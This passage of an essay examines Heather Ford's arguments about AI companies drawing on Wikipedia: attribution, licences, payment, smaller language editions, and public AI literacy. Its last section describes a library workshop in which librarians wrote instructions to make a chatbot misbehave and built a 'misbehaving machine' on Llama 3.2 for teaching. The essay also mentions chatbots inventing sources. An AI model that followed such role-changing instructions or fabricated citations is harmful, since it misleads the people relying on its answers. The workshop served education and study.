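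Leading models have nevertheless kept improving through 2026, after several years of AI text spreading across the web. This counts against simple predictions that training on AI text would soon make them worse. It doesn't prove that Wikipedia's condition is irrelevant to them, because developers filter their training text, keep older material, and improve models in other ways, such as rewarding correct answers to problems that software can check.

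It seems more likely that articles will simply go out of date. Wikimedia Deutschland points out that generative AI can summarise existing knowledge but does not find forgotten objects in archives or photograph places that nobody has documented properly. If volunteers stop doing these things, a model may still write excellent prose, but it may describe the world as it was when the volunteers stopped. *Death by AI* also predicts this outcome, which could happen even if the models themselves do not get worse.

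### Smaller languages

Ford expects the effects to differ between languages. She suggested in 2023 that language models might improve English Wikipedia while doing less for smaller editions, which would make English even more dominant. Good machine translation could add to the problem by filling small editions with articles on subjects that other people chose.

Her example was Cebuano, a language of the Philippines. Its Wikipedia was the second largest by number of articles, but automated scripts had produced almost all of them. Years before ChatGPT, a bot wrote most of the articles by inserting database entries about species and places into standard sentences. Zuckerman's post is therefore not quite right to present the edition as a case of machine translation that reflects the priorities of English-language authors, because the topics came more from the databases than from English Wikipedia's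 authors. Cebuano speakers didn't choose the topics either, so Ford's underlying point, that an edition can be enormous and contain very little that its own community chose to write, still holds.

Chatbots make this easier to repeat, because anyone can now ask one for a fluent article on any subject, while the Cebuano bot needed a programmer and a suitable database. Small communities have few people to check the results. Lighton Phiri of the University of Zambia said at the Foundation's showcase that only ten people from Zambia contributed to Wikipedia in May 2023.

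Smaller editions may be less affected by the decline in search traffic, since Tarkowski and Valdelli say that Google always sent most of its visitors to the large ones. The data are too noisy to settle this. Reeves and colleagues found that page views fell in only one language with access to ChatGPT, Swahili, where they dropped by 8.5 per cent, but the Swahili edition has so few readers that a few unusual days can distort the figure.

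Volunteers can also adopt the technology on their own terms. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of how WikiVault reshaped Korean Wikipedia, treats AI as something a community can take over and use, whereas Ford's Cebuano example is about automation that leaves the community out. The study also cites what Zhou and colleagues call a "paradox of participation". Experienced editors can handle AI-assisted work because they already know Wikipedia's unwritten norms, but newcomers often have to make important editorial judgements before they have learned those norms. Veterans can catch the resulting mistakes in a large edition, but in one with ten active editors, the newcomer may be the only person who looks at the article.

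## Ford's proposals on attribution, licences and public understanding

Ford calls the present period one of "extractivism". According to Zuckerman's report of her 2023 talk, she uses the word for technology companies' attempt to extract and synthesise almost the entire web as a stand-in for all human knowledge. She argues that this strips out the local detail and context of the original pages.

The mining metaphor only partly fits, because copying Wikipedia doesn't use up its articles the way mining uses up ore. Copying harms volunteers less directly, through lost credit for their work and fewer visitors who might correct it. Heavy automated use can also disrupt services for other users. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation thinks traffic from OpenAI's agents may have contributed to a partial outage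 of Wikidata's query service.

Ford also criticises the usual idea of openness, which she thinks is about developers and their computers and neglects the people who produce and read the content. By that standard, Wikidata succeeds if software can download it easily, even if its volunteers can't find out where their statements went. An open licence gives everybody the same permission to copy and adapt a work, but only a company with a data centre can use that permission on the whole of Wikipedia at once. Ford called for a new definition of openness. Zuckerman's post doesn't give her wording, but her proposals suggest what it would include.

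### Attribution in chat and voice

Her main proposal is a campaign for verifiability. It would press for forms of attribution that work in chatbots and voice assistants, so that users could trace an answer to a source they can challenge. She also wants research on how verifiability affects the survival of projects like Wikipedia. As Zuckerman's post describes it, the campaign is more a general aim than a plan, because the post names nobody to run it and no standard for companies to meet.

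Attribution is harder with voice because a smart speaker can't display a footnote. In 2018 the Wikipedia editor Barbara Page described hearing Amazon's Alexa read her writing aloud without attribution. The Wikimedia movement has since produced a sound logo that devices could play with such answers. In July 2025 an editor complained that no outside company had adopted it after two years. The comment appeared below *Knowledge manipulation on Russia's Wikipedia fork*, a research round-up by Smallbones, E mln e and colleagues in the Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. Even if Amazon played the sound, listeners would learn only that the answer came from somewhere on Wikipedia. To meet Ford's standard, the device would have to name the article when asked or send a link to the listener's phone.

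How much of an answer a company can trace to its sources depends on how its software produced the answer. In retrieval, a chatbot searches the web, copies passages into the prompt next to the user's question, and writes a reply from them. The software has the address of every page it fetched, so it can link to them, and in 2026 many chatbots do. However, current chatbots often link to a page that does not support the sentence beside the link.

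Tracing a sentence to training data is a different problem, because thousands of documents give a fact such as the date of Hosni Mubarak's resignation, and training combines their influence in the same set of numbers. A developer who has kept the training text can search it for passages that match an answer word for word. A match proves that the sentence was in the training text, but not that the model relied on that copy rather than on hundreds of others. Researchers can also estimate how strongly particular documents influenced an answer, but the calculations require a lot of computation for large models and produce a ranking of documents, not a citation. Outsiders can't do even the simple search without access to the training text, which is one reason *An endangered species* calls on big technology companies to be more transparent about their use of Wikipedia.

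Developers can avoid some of this by having models look facts up. Wikimedia Deutschland has worked on this since 2024 in its Wikidata Embedding Project, with the software companies DataStax and Jina AI. A model from Jina AI turns Wikidata's entries into vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for entries with similar meanings. Software converts a user's question in the same way, finds the closest entries and passes them to a language model. Developers can then name Wikidata as the source, as Wikimedia Deutschland points out. The database is free, so small open-source projects can use it as well as large companies.

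The project makes attribution possible but can't force developers to provide it. It also can't supply the references that many Wikidata statements lack. Ford had raised this gap in a discussion on the blog of the journal Big Data & Society (2020).

### Flagging what nobody can verify

Ford also wants AI systems to flag unverifiable information and steer users away from it. Developers could do this with existing methods for a chatbot that searches. After drafting an answer, the chatbot would compare each sentence with the pages it had retrieved, link each supported sentence to its source, and mark or delete the rest. Onweller and colleagues used much the same comparison in their study of citations. A chatbot as strict as their judging model would also flag some sound sentences.

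Flags would be less useful on answers that come only from a model's training. Nearly every sentence would need one, including the statement that Paris is the capital of France, and people soon ignore a warning that appears everywhere. It would make more sense to reserve flags for claims that could do serious harm, such as an accusation of fraud against a named mayor.

Steering users away from unsourced information can exclude the knowledge of communities that pass it on by word of mouth and have few publications to cite. Jankowski and colleagues, Ford among them, criticise Wikimedia's exclusive reliance on Western forms of evidence and point to research on using oral sources. A chatbot that avoided everything without a published source would repeat the exclusion that first made Ford critical of Wikipedia. Showing such knowledge but labelling it as unsourced would do less damage.

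### What the licences require

In Ford's view, open licences currently signal nothing to AI companies. She thinks they should signal that a work is public knowledge, and that anyone who reuses it should keep it verifiable.

Wikipedia's text licence, CC BY-SA, requires people who republish the text to credit it and to release any adaptation under the same licence, a condition known as share-alike. Wikidata uses CC0, under which contributors give up their rights in the data, so people can reuse it without mentioning Wikidata.

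Stricter licence wording would not achieve what Ford wants, because a copyright licence binds only people who need permission. Copyright protects the wording of an article but not the facts in it, so anyone may state that Mubarak resigned on 11 February 2011 without crediting the editors who recorded it. American law also allows some copying of protected text without permission as fair use. CC0 imposes no conditions, and if training a model is fair use, its developer can also disregard those of CC BY-SA.

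That question is before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, in a group of copyright cases against OpenAI that includes the *New York Times*'s. The US government told the court in September 2026 that training is generally fair use, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), though the government's brief is only advisory. On 29 October the Wikimedia Foundation asked to file its own brief. Rijo (2026), in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, reports that the Foundation agrees with OpenAI that training is probably fair use, but agrees with the publishers that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. A chatbot that fetched and reproduced Wikipedia pages in this way would have to give credit and follow the share-alike condition. By 2 November the judge had not said whether he would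 accept the brief.

If the court adopted the Foundation's view, companies would be legally required to provide attribution where they can do so most easily. The requirement would still not cover Wikidata. A company also might not have to attribute a single fact that its chatbot retrieved from an article and reworded, since the chatbot would have copied no protected wording.

Some critics would start by changing Wikidata's licence. The media scholars Zachary McDowell and Matthew Vetter argue that CC0 estranges volunteers from their work, because companies can turn it into products without acknowledging it. Tilman Bayer, who reviewed their paper for the Signpost, objected that CC0 fits the Wikimedia movement's own definition of a free licence, and noted that they cited no concrete evidence of how much Wikidata content Google Search uses. An editor who knows McDowell and Vetter replied that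 such evidence would be hard to find. The editor thought Wikidata could not function without CC0, but agreed with the paper about volunteers' frustration, because AI companies now treat Wikipedia as if it were CC0 too.

One practical argument for CC0 is that an answer combining 500 statements might need 500 credits under a stricter licence. Wikidata's volunteers can still record the source of each statement without legally requiring reusers to repeat it. Better references would help readers who reach Wikidata, whatever its licence.

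### Payment, leverage and free access

A contract can impose duties that copyright can't, and the Foundation already has contracts with AI companies through Wikimedia Enterprise, its paid data service. Google became the first publicly known customer in 2022, according to Storyboard18. On 15 January 2026, Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners for the first time, but did not list OpenAI.

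Customers pay for fast and reliable delivery. They can request the latest version of an article, download a whole language edition from files updated every hour, or receive edits as volunteers make them. The content remains free, so Google pays for this service, not a licence for Wikidata.

Wikimedia Deutschland supports the service because it thinks free knowledge needs fair conditions. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Grapples With New Challenges From AI* goes further, arguing that every company that trains generative AI on Wikipedia should pay, if only out of self-interest, because good new articles cost money to sustain.

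Payments from companies help keep Wikipedia running, but they don't ensure that chatbot users see a source. Ford complained in 2023 that Enterprise lacked guidance on citation. The 2026 announcement includes praise for the partners' contribution to transparency but no mention of a duty to credit articles. The Foundation could require credit in its contracts, though a company that disliked the terms could still use the free copies.

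In a 2024 talk that Bjork-James summarises, Brent Hecht, a Northwestern University researcher who now works at Microsoft, argued that AI companies depend on Wikipedia and other content producers, and risk destroying the source of their knowledge. He concluded that Wikimedia should use its power to withhold content when it negotiates with these companies.

The Foundation can't take back what it has already released, because Creative Commons licences are irrevocable and copies are widespread. It could restrict companies' access to its servers, and so to recent edits, which matter most when chatbots answer questions about current events. That gives it leverage, but restrictions tight enough to inconvenience Microsoft could also shut out researchers and small developers who can't afford a contract.

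Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, opposes such walls. If a child learns from an editor's work that carbon dioxide traps heat, she asks, does it matter whether the child read it on Wikipedia or heard it from Siri? It matters very little for a correct and uncontroversial fact, and reuse by machines brings Wikipedia's knowledge to people who would never have opened the article. Ford's argument is stronger when the answer is wrong or disputed, because the child needs a way to find that out. The two positions can be combined, since White also objects to uses that "threaten open access itself", and a chatbot can cite an article without making it any less free.

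### The manifesto and the Foundation's power

The Wikimedia Foundation makes most of these decisions, but Ford wants Wikipedians and other people who produce data to be at the centre of the debate. In the Institute of Network Cultures' *How to Study Wikipedia's Neutrality* (2025), she pointed out that the Foundation decides what to do, if anything, about technology companies that use its data "contrary to license obligations". She was responding to draft advice in which the Foundation suggested that researchers ask whether their communications would weaken or strengthen Wikipedia. Ford thought this left no room for people who believe Wikipedia is too dominant or "too close to Big Tech".

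The October 2026 brief lends some support to her complaint. In it, the Foundation accepts that companies can probably train on Wikipedia's text legally without following its licence. The volunteers who wrote the text own the copyright, but few of them could afford to argue otherwise in court.

The manifesto that Ford and nine co-authors launched in 2025 turns such concerns into a research programme. Its first principle is "Map the dispossession of the commons", where a commons is something that a community maintains and anyone may use. Ford and her co-authors want researchers to trace Wikimedia's data through copyright law and the public domain, and to ask who benefits from its being free. Under other principles, they call for research on the Foundation's power, how algorithms circulate Wikimedia's data, and how people interpret that data when they encounter it in chatbots.

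Jankowski and colleagues explain dispossession in their commentary on the manifesto. They argue that Wikipedians freed knowledge from restrictive copyright by summarising, paraphrasing and quoting it, then gave the result away. Google and other companies "recaptured this gift" in products that neither credit the volunteers nor let users improve the original. A newspaper could make a similar complaint about Wikipedia, which summarises its reporting without paying for it. Wikipedia's best defence is that it cites the newspaper and lets everyone reuse the summary, so the charge of dispossession against the companies depends heavily on missing attribution.

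In a short, mostly descriptive review of the manifesto for The Signpost, E mln e noted that research on the dispossession of the commons already existed, and that the authors seemed to want to encourage more of it and strengthen the academic community in the field. This description is fair, because the manifesto poses questions and makes no demands of AI companies. Researchers could start by tracing the Egyptian revolution's end date from Wikipedia to Wikidata, a fact box and a chatbot, and recording where its citation disappeared. This would provide some of the evidence that Bayer found missing, as far as companies' secrecy allows.

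### Teaching people how chatbots fail

Ford's recent work is aimed at the public as well as companies. The grants database CivicGraph's summary of her fellowship describes the information people get from Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT as "almost always stripped of its human origins". Besides mapping the people behind these systems, Ford plans to redesign the systems with members of the public and use the new designs to teach critical AI literacy. This includes knowing how to use AI and being able to question how it is made and whom it serves.

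The Time for Trust podcast interview *Prof Heather Ford on how to build AI systems we can trust* starts from the puzzle that people tell surveys they are sceptical of AI, yet trust it more in experiments than those answers suggest. The interview considers whether literacy can help people decide when trust is justified, and how much teaching should cover AI as it could be, as well as AI as it is.

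Ford had by then tried one approach with librarians. Ford, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Hacking AI Chatbots for Critical AI Literacy in the Library*, argue that people should learn when, how and why AI doesn't work. They recruited 14 librarians from a university, a vocational college and two public library groups in Greater Sydney. Some already knew of students asking for help finding a book or article that a chatbot had invented, which one librarian called "chasing reference ghosts".

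In the first workshop, the researchers used Brian Hood's case to show how an AI error can harm someone. The librarians then asked ChatGPT for sources and checked whether those sources existed. They also wrote questions and rated them for absurdity and for how well an AI could answer them. They wrote instructions to make a chatbot misbehave, such as telling it to answer as Donald Trump.

The researchers built a "misbehaving machine" from this material. They first fine-tuned a small language model on the librarians' questions and answers, but it was too erratic to hold people's attention. The second version gave Meta's Llama 3.2 a random question with one of the misbehaving instructions, and displayed both beside the answer. It also showed an "uncertainty" score, calculated by multiplying the instruction's misbehaviour rating by the question's absurdity and dividing by the question's answerability.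 The libraries exhibited the machine for four weeks in November 2024. Visitors could take home a postcard advising them to "Always go elsewhere to verify answers".

The librarians' average confidence rose on all six survey questions. It rose most for helping a client use a language model to answer a question, from 3.17 to 4.7, and less for the librarians' own use. One wrote that they now doubted the language model instead of their own skill at prompting it. Two others reported that the project had not made them more confident.

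These results are encouraging but weak. Only 10 of the 14 librarians answered the second survey, so the averages could have risen partly because less confident people dropped out. The published scale is also unclear, since one average is 5.1 but the highest value in the key is 5. More importantly, the surveys measured confidence rather than skill. Ford and colleagues did not test whether the librarians had become better at spotting false answers, or what the exhibition's visitors learned.

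The machine's errors were also easier to recognise than the ones people usually encounter. A chatbot imitating Donald Trump shows how easily an instruction can change an answer, and the uncertainty score was based on people's ratings, not the model's reliability. A harder exercise would use a plausible sentence with a link to a real page that doesn't support it, which is closer to what a library's clients will find when they ask a chatbot a question.
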